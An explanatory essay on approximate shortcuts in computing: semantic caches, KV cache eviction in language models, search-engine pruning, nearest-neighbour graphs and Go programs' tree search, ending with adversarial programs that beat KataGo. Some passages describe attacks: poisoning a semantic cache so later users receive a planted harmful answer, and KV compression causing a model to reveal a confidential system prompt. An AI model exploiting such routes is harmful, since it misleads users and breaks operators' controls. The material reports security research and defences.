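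Adjusting the similarity threshold cannot always stop a cache from reusing an answer for the wrong question. Suppose the stored question is how to pause a subscription. A question about cancelling has a similarity of 0.95 to it, while the paraphrase "Can I put my plan on hold?" has only 0.88. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the question about cancelling. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, and add that a cleverer comparison of the embeddings won't help if the embeddings have lost the detail that separates two questions.

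Measured error rates vary widely. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about 10% of reused answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut this to 3% with one of the models tested, but the cache then answered only about a fifth of the questions it could have. Xin and Abouelseoud report that a loose threshold gave wrong answers to 11–34% of requests on their benchmarks. Those requests include ones the cache passed on to the model, so the error rate among reused answers alone was higher. However, they also checked a sample by hand and found that the benchmarks' labels were unreliable for very similar questions, which makes the true rates lower.

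Some caches adapt a stored result to the details of each new request. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a cache that stores a small program that builds answers of a given form, so a request for a different item produces a different answer. On 10,000 artificial shopping requests that differed only in such details, it handled over 97% from the cache, and about 2% of its answers were wrong. When the verbs also varied, it handled 84% and made more errors. It also failed on some instructions that were split over several sentences. The design handled the changes in detail that its designers had anticipated, but was still prone to errors when the phrasing changed.

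Another approach is to check borderline matches before using them. Xin and Abouelseoud tried a small model that reads the new question and the stored answer together. A perfect checker would have raised the share of requests answered from the cache by 20–28 percentage points at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf checker raised it by 0.9 to 3.1 points on conversational questions and made results worse on web searches. A checker trained on examples from each dataset beat a fixed threshold in all 18 comparisons on three datasets. But training made results worse on several years of customer-support messages because the traffic changed over time.

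One could also set a different threshold for each stored question, as vCache does. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites vCache's results as evidence against a single threshold, because the similarities of right and wrong matches overlap heavily and the best threshold varies from question to question. vCache learns its thresholds from experience and aims to keep errors below a chosen rate, but it counts only disagreements with the language model as errors. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this type with models that answered only 8–38% of questions correctly, and 62–92% of the reused answers were wrong. The cache was mostly reproducing the models' own mistakes, which lie outside the failure region.

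All of these tests used single questions or requests. In a conversation, "What about the other one?" may mean something different each time, and a cache that uses only the latest message cannot distinguish these meanings. One can identify this class of failure by inspecting the cache key, as with chess repetitions. Xin and Abouelseoud cite a November 2026 study by Atalar and colleagues, who found that in five sets of conversations, similarity ranked an acceptable reuse above an unacceptable one only 62–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

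An attacker can exploit the fact that similar questions may need different answers. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a common question, adds text that makes the model give a harmful answer, and sends it to the service. The cache stores that answer with the altered question, which is still similar enough to the common one that later users who ask the innocent version receive the harmful answer. Their defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest becomes more similar to the new question, which suggests that someone added the deleted part. It also checks whether that part influenced the stored answer. This blocked 82–98% of the planted answers while rejecting 5% of legitimate matches.

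### Dropping parts of a language model's working memory

A language model also keeps a cache while it processes and generates text. For each token so far, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. (A key here is a description that the layer compares with later tokens, not a label for looking up a stored answer.) To process the next token, the layer compares it with all the earlier keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Storing the keys and values means the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This is harmless because the stored numbers are the same ones it would have recomputed.

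The cache grows with the length of the text and can fill the computer's memory. Many systems therefore evict some entries, which can change the answers. StreamingLLM, one of the simplest rules, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and drops everything between. The first few matter because models give them a large share of the attention weight regardless of what they contain, and the output deteriorates badly without them. Other rules are designed to keep the entries that matter most. H2O, for example, keeps those that have received the most attention weight so far.

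In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five such rules on two models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Their 541 prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a certain language. As compression increased, some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. When a prompt contained several instructions, the model almost always followed the language requirement under light compression but soon ignored it under heavier compression. The pattern varied by rule and by model.

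They then compressed a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The prompt contained an order not to reveal the instructions, followed by a task. With the uncompressed prompt, the model kept the instructions secret when a user asked for them. Once the prompt was compressed, the model began to reveal them, though it still performed the task well. At very high compression it revealed less, because it had lost the text it would have revealed. A test at only light and extreme compression could therefore miss the range in which the secrecy order fails.

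The position of an instruction explains part of this. StreamingLLM keeps the end of the prompt, so it drops most of the secrecy instruction before it drops any of the task. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by counting the surviving cache entries. When they swapped the two parts, performance on the task fell quickly. SnapKV showed a similarly strong bias, which may have a similar cause. It keeps the entries that get the most attention weight from the last stretch of the prompt, and in the original order that stretch belonged to the task.

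The number of entries that survive from each instruction does not fully explain the failures. An eviction rule called K-Norm removed almost equal shares of both instructions, yet the model still lost much of its ability to follow the task and keep the secret, apparently because K-Norm dropped the wrong words. When Chen and colleagues protected selected keywords from eviction, the model followed its instructions better at the same level of compression. Forcing the rules to evict equally from each instruction also reduced the leaks.

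An overseer who knows the rule and the prompt can work out which tokens StreamingLLM will drop, but it is harder to predict what information the model will lose with them. By the later layers, each entry already contains information from earlier tokens, so an instruction may still work after most of its words are dropped, or fail after losing a single "not". The outcome depends on what the network learned during training. Training also determines which differences a semantic cache ignores. Slate and Atkin could name the rules of chess that their key ignored because they had written the key, but nobody decided what an embedding would leave out. A list of details it may miss, such as negations and numbers, therefore has to come from experience, and a new embedding model may need a new list.

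## Index pruning and early termination in web search

A web search engine also does much of its work before anyone enters a query. It builds an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word. To answer a query, the engine reads the lists for the query's words, scores each page by adding up what each word contributes, and returns the k pages with the highest scores. A rare word usually contributes more than a common one because it narrows the subject more.

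The reference computation scores every page that contains at least one of the query's words. This takes too much computation for large engines, which, as Ding and Suel note, process thousands of queries per second over billions of pages. *Efficient Query Processing for Scalable Web Search* (Tonellotto, Macdonald and Ounis, 2018) cites tests on 50 million English pages in which scoring every match took an average of 61 milliseconds for two-word queries and 1,271 milliseconds for queries of six or more words. Most of that time is spent scoring pages the user will never see.

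### WAND in its exact and inexact forms

WAND, short for "weak AND", skips pages that cannot reach the top k. For each word, the index stores the largest contribution the word makes to any page's score. Adding these maxima for the words on a page gives an upper bound on the page's score. The engine works through the lists in order of page number and keeps the k best pages so far. The lowest of their scores is the threshold a new page must beat.

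Suppose someone searches for "otter river map", k is 2, and the best pages so far score 8 and 6. The threshold is 6, and the engine has reached these positions in the lists:

| Word | Largest contribution to any page | Next page in the list |
|---|---|---|
| river | 3 | 31 |
| map | 2 | 40 |
| otter | 5 | 90 |

1. The engine adds the maxima from the top, which gives 3, then 5, then 10.
2. The total first passes 6 at "otter", whose next page is 90. Any page before 90 can contain only "river" and "map", so it scores at most 5.
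3. The engine therefore moves every list forward to page 90, without scoring anything in between.
4. Suppose page 90 contains all three words and scores 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. It replaces the page that scored 6, and the threshold rises to 7.

This form of WAND is sound, like alpha-beta pruning, so it can fail only by saving too little time. Its upper bounds are looser for long queries, because few pages reach the maximum for many words at once. Even so, in the tests on 50 million pages, WAND was about 4 times as fast as scoring every match for two-word queries and 17 times as fast for those of six or more words. The scoring formula can matter more than query length. Tonellotto and colleagues cite a study in which WAND skipped more than 90% of pages with one common formula, but with others it evaluated 20% of the list entries when k was 10 and almost all of them when k was 1,000.

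WAND also benefits from the contrast between rare and common words. Some newer engines use a neural network to choose the words and weights for each page, which can reduce this contrast. According to *An Approximate Algorithm for Maximum Inner Product Search over Streaming Sparse Vectors* (2023), the upper bounds then become more alike and WAND skips less.

Engineers can make WAND faster by multiplying the threshold by a factor F greater than 1. *Dynamic Superblock Pruning for Fast Learned Sparse Retrieval* (2025) describes overestimating the threshold as a common strategy. With F = 1.75, the threshold in the example becomes 10.5. No page can score more than 10, so the engine stops and misses page 90. Like forward pruning in chess, this discards candidates without proof that they can be safely ignored.

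The threshold starts at zero and rises as the engine finds good pages, so pages late in the order are more likely to be skipped. The engine would have scored page 90 if it had come first. A query that matches fewer than k pages, such as one for a very rare word, loses nothing because the threshold stays at zero and multiplying it by F has no effect. When the engine does miss a page, that page can score at most F times as much as the lowest-scoring page returned.

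Macdonald, Tonellotto and Ounis confirmed the effect of page order on the same kind of collection in *Effect of Dynamic Pruning Safety on Learning to Rank Effectiveness*, with page numbers up to 50 million and k = 1,000. At F = 1.75, the pages the engine lost had an average number of about 35 million, while their replacements averaged 11 million. Relevant pages were spread evenly through the numbering, so the order itself caused the bias. Some engines number pages by a fixed quality score, so their losses would fall on the pages with the lowest scores.

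A test of the first 20 results would have missed all this, because their quality did not change. Over 50 test queries, however, the engine found 1,849 relevant pages instead of 1,931. That can matter because many engines pass the top 1,000 pages to a slower, trained ranking program. In this experiment, that program sometimes promoted a page from as low as 935th place into the top 20. Its results were better at F = 1.75 than with exact WAND, which the design gives no reason to expect, but they tended to get worse as F increased further.

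### Deleting parts of the index

Static index pruning deletes entries from the index before any query arrives, so the same deletions apply to every query. In *Static Index Pruning For Information Retrieval Systems*, Carmel, Cohen and colleagues (2001) removed entries whose contribution to a score fell below a cutoff, and compared using one fixed cutoff with setting a separate cutoff for each word. They report that both methods made the index much smaller with only a minor effect on results.

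Each kind of pruning rule puts different queries at risk. A uniform cutoff keeps the entries for rare words, because those entries add a lot to a page's score, but it may remove a common word's whole list. In the extreme case, the index leaves out words such as "the" and "who" altogether, which makes pages about the band The Who hard to find.

Suppose a search engine prunes its index by keeping only the 1,000 highest-scoring pages for each word. Every one-word query still gets the right top 10, and a word that appears on fewer than 1,000 pages keeps all its entries. Longer queries can go wrong, because the best page may score fairly well on every word without making the top 1,000 for any of them. For example, a page that scores 2 on each of three words has a total of 6 and should beat a page that scores 5 on one word and 0 on the others. But if 1,000 pages score higher than 2 on each word,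 the better page is dropped from all three lists. Phrase searches are especially vulnerable, because the engine can match a phrase on a page only if it has kept that page's entries for every word in the phrase.

A list of deleted index entries is easy to interpret, unlike a list of deleted weights in a neural network. Each entry names a word and a page, so deleting it can affect only queries that contain the word and for which the page might have ranked highly.

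Some systems delete whole passages they judge to be low quality. *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning* (2024) reports removing more than 25% of passages with no statistically significant loss of search quality. Search quality here is an average over test queries, so it would hardly change if a deleted passage contained the only answer to a question almost nobody asks.

Engines can avoid permanent deletion by dividing the index into tiers. They search a small tier of favoured pages first and turn to a larger one only when they seem to need it. Google had a second tier, the supplemental index, from 2003. Koppula and Cutts (2007) write in *Supplemental goes mainstream* that its pages often had complex addresses or a low PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance. They say the supplemental index was especially useful for queries that returned few results from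 the main index.

If an engine searches the second tier only when the first returns too few results, queries with rare words are fairly unlikely to miss good pages, because they trigger the wider search. Queries made of ordinary words are more likely to miss them. The first tier may return thousands of mediocre pages, so the engine never checks the second tier for an obscure page that answers the question better.

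In December 2007, Google began searching its whole index for every query. In *The Ultimate Fate of Supplemental Results* (2007), it told users to expect more relevant pages, "especially for non-English queries". A possible explanation is that pages in other languages had fewer links and so ended up in the second tier more often, but the announcement gives no figures or reason for the difference.

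### Searching a graph of neighbours

Word matching fails when the question and the answer use different words. Many systems that retrieve text for language models therefore compare embeddings, as semantic caches do. The reference computation measures the distance from the query to every stored embedding and returns the nearest. This is slow with millions or billions of embeddings, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search.

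The most popular methods build a graph in which each stored point has links to a limited number of others, mostly nearby. A search then works as follows:

1. It starts at a fixed entry point and keeps a list of the L points closest to the query so far.
2. It takes the closest point on the list that it has not yet examined, follows that point's links, and measures the distance from each linked point to the query.
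3. It adds these points to the list and drops all but the closest L.
4. It stops when it has examined every point on the list.

Graph-based search assumes that some path leads from the entry point to the answer through points close enough to the query to stay on the candidate list. In *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, Indyk and Xu (2023) used the design of three popular methods, DiskANN, HNSW and NSG, to construct data that violates this assumption. The points lie on a plane, most of them in a large block far from the query. Two smaller blocks each contain 10% of the points, and the answer lies on its own, closer to the query than either small block. The graph links to the answer from the farther small block but not from the nearer one.

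A search that reaches the nearer block fills its list with points from that block, since they are all closer to the query than anything in the farther block. It has to examine the whole nearer block before it tries the farther one, so if L is less than 10% of the data, it stops without finding the answer. In most runs, DiskANN found none of the five nearest neighbours until it had scanned at least 10% of the data, and HNSW and NSG also did badly below that level. With L set to 10%, ten popular methods found between 0% and 42% of the five nearest neighbours on average.

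DiskANN has a slower way of building the graph that avoids the problem by considering every other point as a possible link for each point. The normal version considers only those that a quick search turns up, and this shortcut causes the failure. Indyk and Xu proved that, with the slower method and the usual settings, the search quickly finds a point at most about three times as far away as the true nearest neighbour, provided the data has few effective dimensions. On the data where the normal version failed, the search found the exact answer in two steps. However, the slower method takes several hundred hours for more than 100,000 points, so it is impractical for most uses.

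No graph can remove the problem for all data. Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026) proved this in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* with a set of mutually perpendicular arrows that start at the same point and have different lengths. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the tips of two arrows is the sum of their squared lengths. Whichever tip is the target, the tip of the shortest other arrow is therefore closest to it, the second shortest comes next, and so on. Comparing distances gives the same results for every target until the search happens to reach the right one, so the comparisons don't help to find it. On average, the search must examine a fixed share of the data, even when the query is identical to a stored point.

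This repeats the information argument, with the order of distances as the summary. The construction needs as many dimensions as there are points, so it doesn't show that ordinary collections of text are this hard to search. The construction also suggests adding artificial points that serve only to guide the search. Daliri and colleagues proved that suitable points restore a guarantee of fast approximate search. In a simple practical version, they added cluster centres equal in number to 5% of the data points. On one standard dataset, this found the nearest neighbour as often as before with about 25% fewer distance calculations.

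### Queries unlike the stored data

The builder chooses the graph's links by comparing stored points with one another, so the graph may guide a search poorly if the query is unlike any of them. Hua, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, note that the theoretical guarantees for these graphs hold only for queries that match or closely resemble the stored data. Text queries to a collection of images or videos are a common exception, because the embeddings of text and pictures tend to occupy different parts of their shared space.

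*Adapting Graph Construction with Learned Matrices for Cross-Modal Vector Search* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which similarity is the sum of the products of the coordinates. The point (0.6, 0.6) has room for one link, to either (1, 0) or (0, 2). The builder links it to (0, 2), because their similarity is 1.2, compared with 0.6 for (1, 0). For the query (3, 1), the best match is (2, 0), which both candidates link to. But a search that starts at (0.6, 0.6) with L = 1 stops there, because the query's similarity is 2.4 to that point and only 2 to (0, 2). A link to (1, 0), which has a similarity of 3 to the query, would have led the search to (2, 0).

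When text queries were run on graphs built from video embeddings with L = 32, between 11.4% and 13.6% of them found none of their ten nearest neighbours, depending on the method. On a collection of images, fewer than 1% of queries missed all ten, but only 24–41% found all ten. A search returns ten results whether or not they are the right ones, so a language model that reads them gets no warning of a miss.

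Several methods repair the graph with links learned from past queries. This helps, but in tests by Wu and colleagues, three of the methods still found all ten neighbours for only 20–25% of the video queries at L = 32 and 30–38% at L = 64. Queries also change. Hua and colleagues found that about 10% of queries on an e-commerce platform were far from those of an earlier period, so links learned from the earlier queries may not help them.

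A stored point can also be hard to find for every query because too few links lead to it. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for Modern AI* (2026) partly attributes HNSW's poor performance on some real data to this problem. The extreme case, a point that no path reaches, is the easiest failure in this section to predict, because a program can list every such point without running any queries. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a procedure that follows all links from the entry point, marks the points it reaches, and adds a link to each point it missed. This guarantees a path to every point, but a search with a short list may still stop before reaching the end of that path.

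## Selective search in Go programs

Go programs also examine only a small part of an enormous search space. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* puts the number of possible moves at about 250 per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Alpha-beta search works poorly with so many moves. It also needs a static evaluation function, and nobody had written a good one for Go by hand.

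Since 2006, most strong Go programs have instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on moves that have done well so far. The classic version is called UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. It builds a tree of positions by repeating these steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it chooses one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
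2. It estimates the value of that position, originally by playing random moves to the end of the game and counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1.
3. It adds the position to the tree and updates the average result of every move on the path.

A visit is one pass through a position. In step 1, UCT tries every move in a position once. After that, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + c√(ln n / m), where Q is the move's average result, m is the move's number of visits, n is the position's number of visits, and c is a constant. It applies the same rule to the opponent's moves, from the opponent's side.

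If a position has had 1,000 visits and c is 0.4, a move with 900 visits gets a bonus of about 0.04, and a move with 20 visits gets about 0.24. UCT therefore returns to the less-visited move if its average is within about 0.2 of the other move's.

### Shallow traps

The reference computation is a full minimax search, and UCT's averages converge to the minimax values if it runs for long enough. A shorter search relies on a move's average result so far being a good guide to its value against best play. The average is a poor guide when the opponent has one winning reply among many harmless ones. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If 29 replies lose for the opponent and one wins, the average after one visit to each is 28/30, or 0.93, although the true value is −1. Further visits gradually shift towards the winning reply, but if the opponent needs several exact moves in a row, the search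 has to find each of them among many alternatives.

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a level-k trap as a position in which the player who just moved can be beaten by force within k plies. They found that about 12% of positions 47 plies into grandmaster chess games offered a move into a trap of level 5 or less. They then ran UCT on four chess positions, letting it examine as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap.

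| Level of trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the move into the trap | True value of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

UCT always rated the losing move below its top-ranked move, but only slightly below in the deeper traps. When the search started inside the trap, with ten times as many visits as minimax needed, UCT found the forced loss at level 3. At level 5 its estimate never fell below −0.15, and at level 7 it found the forced loss in only some runs. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time searching more than five plies deep, past the point where the game should have ended.

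*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), by the same three researchers, examines soft traps, in which the opponent can force a large advantage rather than a win. The researchers compared two-ply and eight-ply minimax searches on 50 complete grandmaster games, and took a significant disagreement about the value of the best move as the sign of a soft trap. Such a disagreement occurred at least once in 52% of the games.

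They also tested whether UCT just needed better estimates than random play provides. With the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess and 50,000 visits per move, UCT was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search that used the same function and examined roughly 1,000 positions. Yet when neither method had any chess knowledge, UCT scored between 74% and 96% against minimax. A good evaluation function helped minimax far more than it helped UCT.

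Ramanujan and colleagues argue that chess has more of these traps than Go. Capturing one piece, the king, decides a chess game, so a single move can turn a good position into an immediate loss. A Go result depends on territory across the whole board, so a game is unlikely to end abruptly after one line of play but continue for dozens of moves after another. This prediction, based on the design of the search and the rules of the games, fits UCT's success in Go and its failure in chess. However, the researchers counted traps only in chess, and Go has narrow lines too, since one exact sequence can decide whether a large group of stones survives.

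### When more search makes the choice worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, constructed games where UCT gets worse with more visits, although one would expect it to improve. Every position in these games is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate.

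Suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1, so every wrong move loses. One ply down, the first player is winning in 100% of positions after the right move and 0% after the wrong move. These shares are 100% and 50% at two plies, 50% and 25% at three, and 75% and 62.5% at four. The difference halves with each ply because both players keep getting chances to go wrong. Most positions in a wide search are at the deepest levels, so its averages for the two moves become almost equal. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, with a large enough exploration constant c, this happens even if the program evaluates every position correctly.

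The experiments used 500 generated games for each setting and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 visits. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the problem was clearest when there were many moves to choose from and the exploration constant c was high. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

They used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in real chess positions and found that 40–50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9. That makes the problem plausible in chess, but they did not show that it happens there. In the artificial games, minimax search also got worse with depth at critical rates of 0.7 or more, whereas in chess it plainly gets better with depth.

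### How a policy prior delays a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A value network estimates who will win from a position, and a policy network estimates, before the search begins, how likely each move is to be chosen. This estimate is called the move's prior. Later programs dropped the random games and evaluated positions with the value network alone. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, uses this kind of search, so good networks can make up for much of UCT's weakness in chess.

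The prior lets a program ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves instead of trying each of them once. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, now the strongest open-source Go program. In each position, the search picks the move with the highest value of

V + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where V is the average value of the positions examined after the move, P is its prior, N is its number of visits, and c is 1.1. The total counts visits to all the moves in that position.

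Suppose one move has taken nearly all of the visits, and the program values an unvisited move at 0.1 less. If values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, 0.1 is five percentage points in the chance of winning. The first move's bonus is small by then, so the search first tries the other move when 1.1 × P × √(total visits) exceeds 0.1, which happens after about (0.1 / (1.1 × P))² total visits. If the other move is still valued at 0.1 less after each visit, its second visit comes after about four times as many total visits, and its tenth after about a hundred times as many.

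| Prior of the move, P | Total visits before its first visit | Before its tenth visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 0.001 | 8,300 | 826,000 |
| 0.0001 | 826,000 | 83 million |

Lowering a move's prior tenfold delays its first visit a hundredfold. One visit is rarely enough to show that a surprising move works, because its value may depend on several exact moves that follow.

These numbers are only a rough guide. They leave out the favourite's own bonus. With that bonus included and a prior of 0.9 for the favourite, the first visits come after about 230, 10,000 and 840,000 visits. The assumed difference of 0.1 matters more. KataGo values an unvisited move at the position's average minus up to 0.2, depending on how much of the total prior the visited moves account for. A difference of 0.2 would quadruple the numbers in the table. But if the favourite starts to look worse during the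 search, the program will try other moves sooner. The numbers count only visits to the position where the move is available, and a position several plies ahead gets only a fraction of the search's total visits.

The rule never discards a move for good, but a move that gets no visits before time runs out is effectively pruned. One can predict from the design that the program will miss good moves with very low priors. A single run of the policy network gives the prior of every move in a position, but most moves with low priors are bad, so a low prior is weak evidence that the program is missing a good move. A log of unvisited moves would have the same problem as the triggers of chess shortcuts, because it would list a large share of the legal moves in almost every position.

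Training can also reinforce a move's low prior. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its policy network learns to predict how the search divided its visits among moves. If the search never visits a good move, the network learns to give that move a low prior, which makes the search even less likely to visit it in the next game.

To counter this, KataGo mixes random noise into the priors for the current position during training, with a weight of 25%. Wu noticed that this sometimes wasn't enough, because the network could misjudge a good move on its first visit and the search would then abandon it. He therefore made the search give each move it had tried at least √(2 × P × total visits) visits, where P is the move's prior after the noise. For a prior of 0.01 and 800 total visits, the minimum is four. Four visits help if the move's benefit shows up quickly, but they can't explore a long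 sequence. KataGo also turns off the noise and other exploration settings in the fast searches that make up most of its training games, because these settings weaken its play.

### Move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, in which it had a strong position until Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones in the centre on move 78. Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, reports in his log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that commentators called the move brilliant and AlphaGo's reply a mistake.

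Google's account of the match gives move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. If that was the prior in AlphaGo's search, then with KataGo's settings the search would have needed hundreds of thousands of visits to the position before it tried the move. AlphaGo's settings were different, so this shows only the rough scale of the delay. But a low probability didn't always keep a move out of AlphaGo's search, since Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance for a human playing move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo found and played.

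According to NPR (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when the value network's output was still around 70%, and that the output only collapsed at move 87. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the game that because the program learns for itself, it is "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". According to beSUCCESS, he added that weaknesses are hard to find through internal tests alone. Neither Hassabis nor Silver blamed the prior or the pruning of moves.

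That explanation came from outside DeepMind. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a player posting as Uberdude suggested that the search had rarely examined the wedge before Lee played it. Programs can reuse analysis from earlier turns, so AlphaGo would have had much less earlier analysis than usual to draw on when it chose its reply. Another player, yoyoma, pointed to a chart showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on the reply. Yoyoma doubted that more time would have helped, because the value estimate stayed high for another eight moves.

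The low prior for move 78 could explain why AlphaGo allowed the position to arise. It cannot by itself explain the bad reply, because once the stone was on the board, the search started from the new position and that prior no longer mattered. Several players thought Black had a better reply one point away. AlphaGo must have undervalued that reply, missed a later move, or misjudged the resulting positions. The value network's high output suggests misjudgement but doesn't rule out the other two explanations. The number of visits each reply received would help settle the question.

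Later programs with the same kind of search don't seem to have this problem. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a KataGo review of the game, the program keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. This suggests that the failure depended on what AlphaGo's networks had learned and was not inevitable under the search rule.

### Training on a known blind spot

Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, describes an attempt to remove known blind spots. Many players consider problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyōron, a Japanese collection from 1713, the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves strange shapes and races between huge groups of stones, and early choices can matter 100 moves later. Go programs were known to be weak at unusual shapes and large fights, and they missed many of the problem's key moves. Thomas Redecker, who had helped write a detailed analysis of the problem,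 had already publicised these failures.

Wu took KataGo's strongest network and trained it for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the new games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to keep its general play strong. Five-sixths of the games from the problem started partway through, mostly from lines that people had analysed. KataGo received the positions but not the human judgements of which moves were best.

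The trained KataGo program found most of the surprising human moves, including one of the strangest, which it rediscovered only in the last few days of training. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo favoured White by 1 or 2. In some lines it still needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move, and in others its estimates were badly overconfident or underconfident.

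So the same search could handle these positions once the networks had learned about them. But people had to find the problem first, and they also supplied many of the starting positions. Jane Street left open whether a more general method could remove such weaknesses. Researchers later found a much more damaging weakness involving stones that form a ring.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Nobody can compute perfect play for a whole game of Go, so it is usually impossible to tell how often a program goes wrong. It is possible in some endgame puzzles, where safe stones divide the board into small independent regions and a solver can analyse each region separately, then combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on such puzzles, including 22 difficult ones from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each of the 22, White moves first and wins by half a point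 if both sides play perfectly.

On these original puzzles, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller also used the solver to play out some of the puzzles perfectly, which gave them 126 mostly easier positions. The success rate on those positions was 98% with 100 visits.

KataGo, using 500 visits per move, then played whole endgames against the solver. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the 126 positions and in every game that started from a set of still easier ones. A small error rate per move adds up over a game. If a program finds a winning move 98.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets six moves in a row right only about 90% of the time.

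More search did not reliably help when Husna and Müller doubled the visit limit ten times, from 100 to 102,400. A weaker network's results mostly improved, but it still solved only about 60% of the hard puzzles at the highest limit. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. This looks like lookahead pathology, but the cause may be different, because the network misjudged many of the positions and Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof does not require such errors.

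A low prior doesn't explain the two mistakes examined closely. In one puzzle, the search gave almost all its visits to a losing move that had started with a low prior, while the value of the only winning move rose and then fell back. In the other, KataGo's estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. It began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when the search continued, so using a longer search to check the earlier answer would have replaced a correct move with a wrong one.

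## Cyclic groups: testing an explanation of failure in Go programs

A Go program takes one shortcut by choosing which moves to search, and its value network is another. The network replaces what Go players call reading, which means working through moves and replies until the outcome is clear. This shortcut relies on the assumption that patterns from the training games also hold in the position on the board.

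Because the network evaluates almost every position in the search and receives the whole board, neither a trigger nor missing information helps to locate its errors. Predicting them from its design requires working out how it computes its estimates. Researchers have tested one such explanation, which KataGo's developer proposed after they found a severe failure in the program. They built a Go program without the suspected feature.

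### Liberties, eyes and rings

Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all of them. An eye is an empty point inside a group. The opponent can play there only if this fills the group's last liberty, because otherwise the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

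Two groups often surround each other before either has two eyes, and the one that runs out of liberties first is captured. Suppose Black's group has five liberties, White's has seven, and they share none. Black needs seven moves to capture White, and White needs five to capture Black, so White wins the race even if Black moves first.

A cyclic group is a ring of stones that surrounds an enemy group and connects to itself. The opponent can capture the ring by surrounding it from outside if the stones inside, which look trapped, have two eyes or enough liberties. Losing a large ring usually means losing the game.

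### A program trained to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, called an adversary, that was trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, rather than against itself as KataGo does in training, and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network to predict the reply. The adversary started with random weights, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

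The first adversary used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

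Wang and colleagues fixed this by hand with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is certain to remain its own. The patched program won all 1,000 games against the same adversary and was nearly as strong as the original. The patch was possible because the error occurs only when KataGo passes, and a program can check whether passing is safe. A program can also detect a ring easily, but finding out whether the ring will survive requires reading ahead through possible moves, which is the work the network replaces.

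The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 973 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

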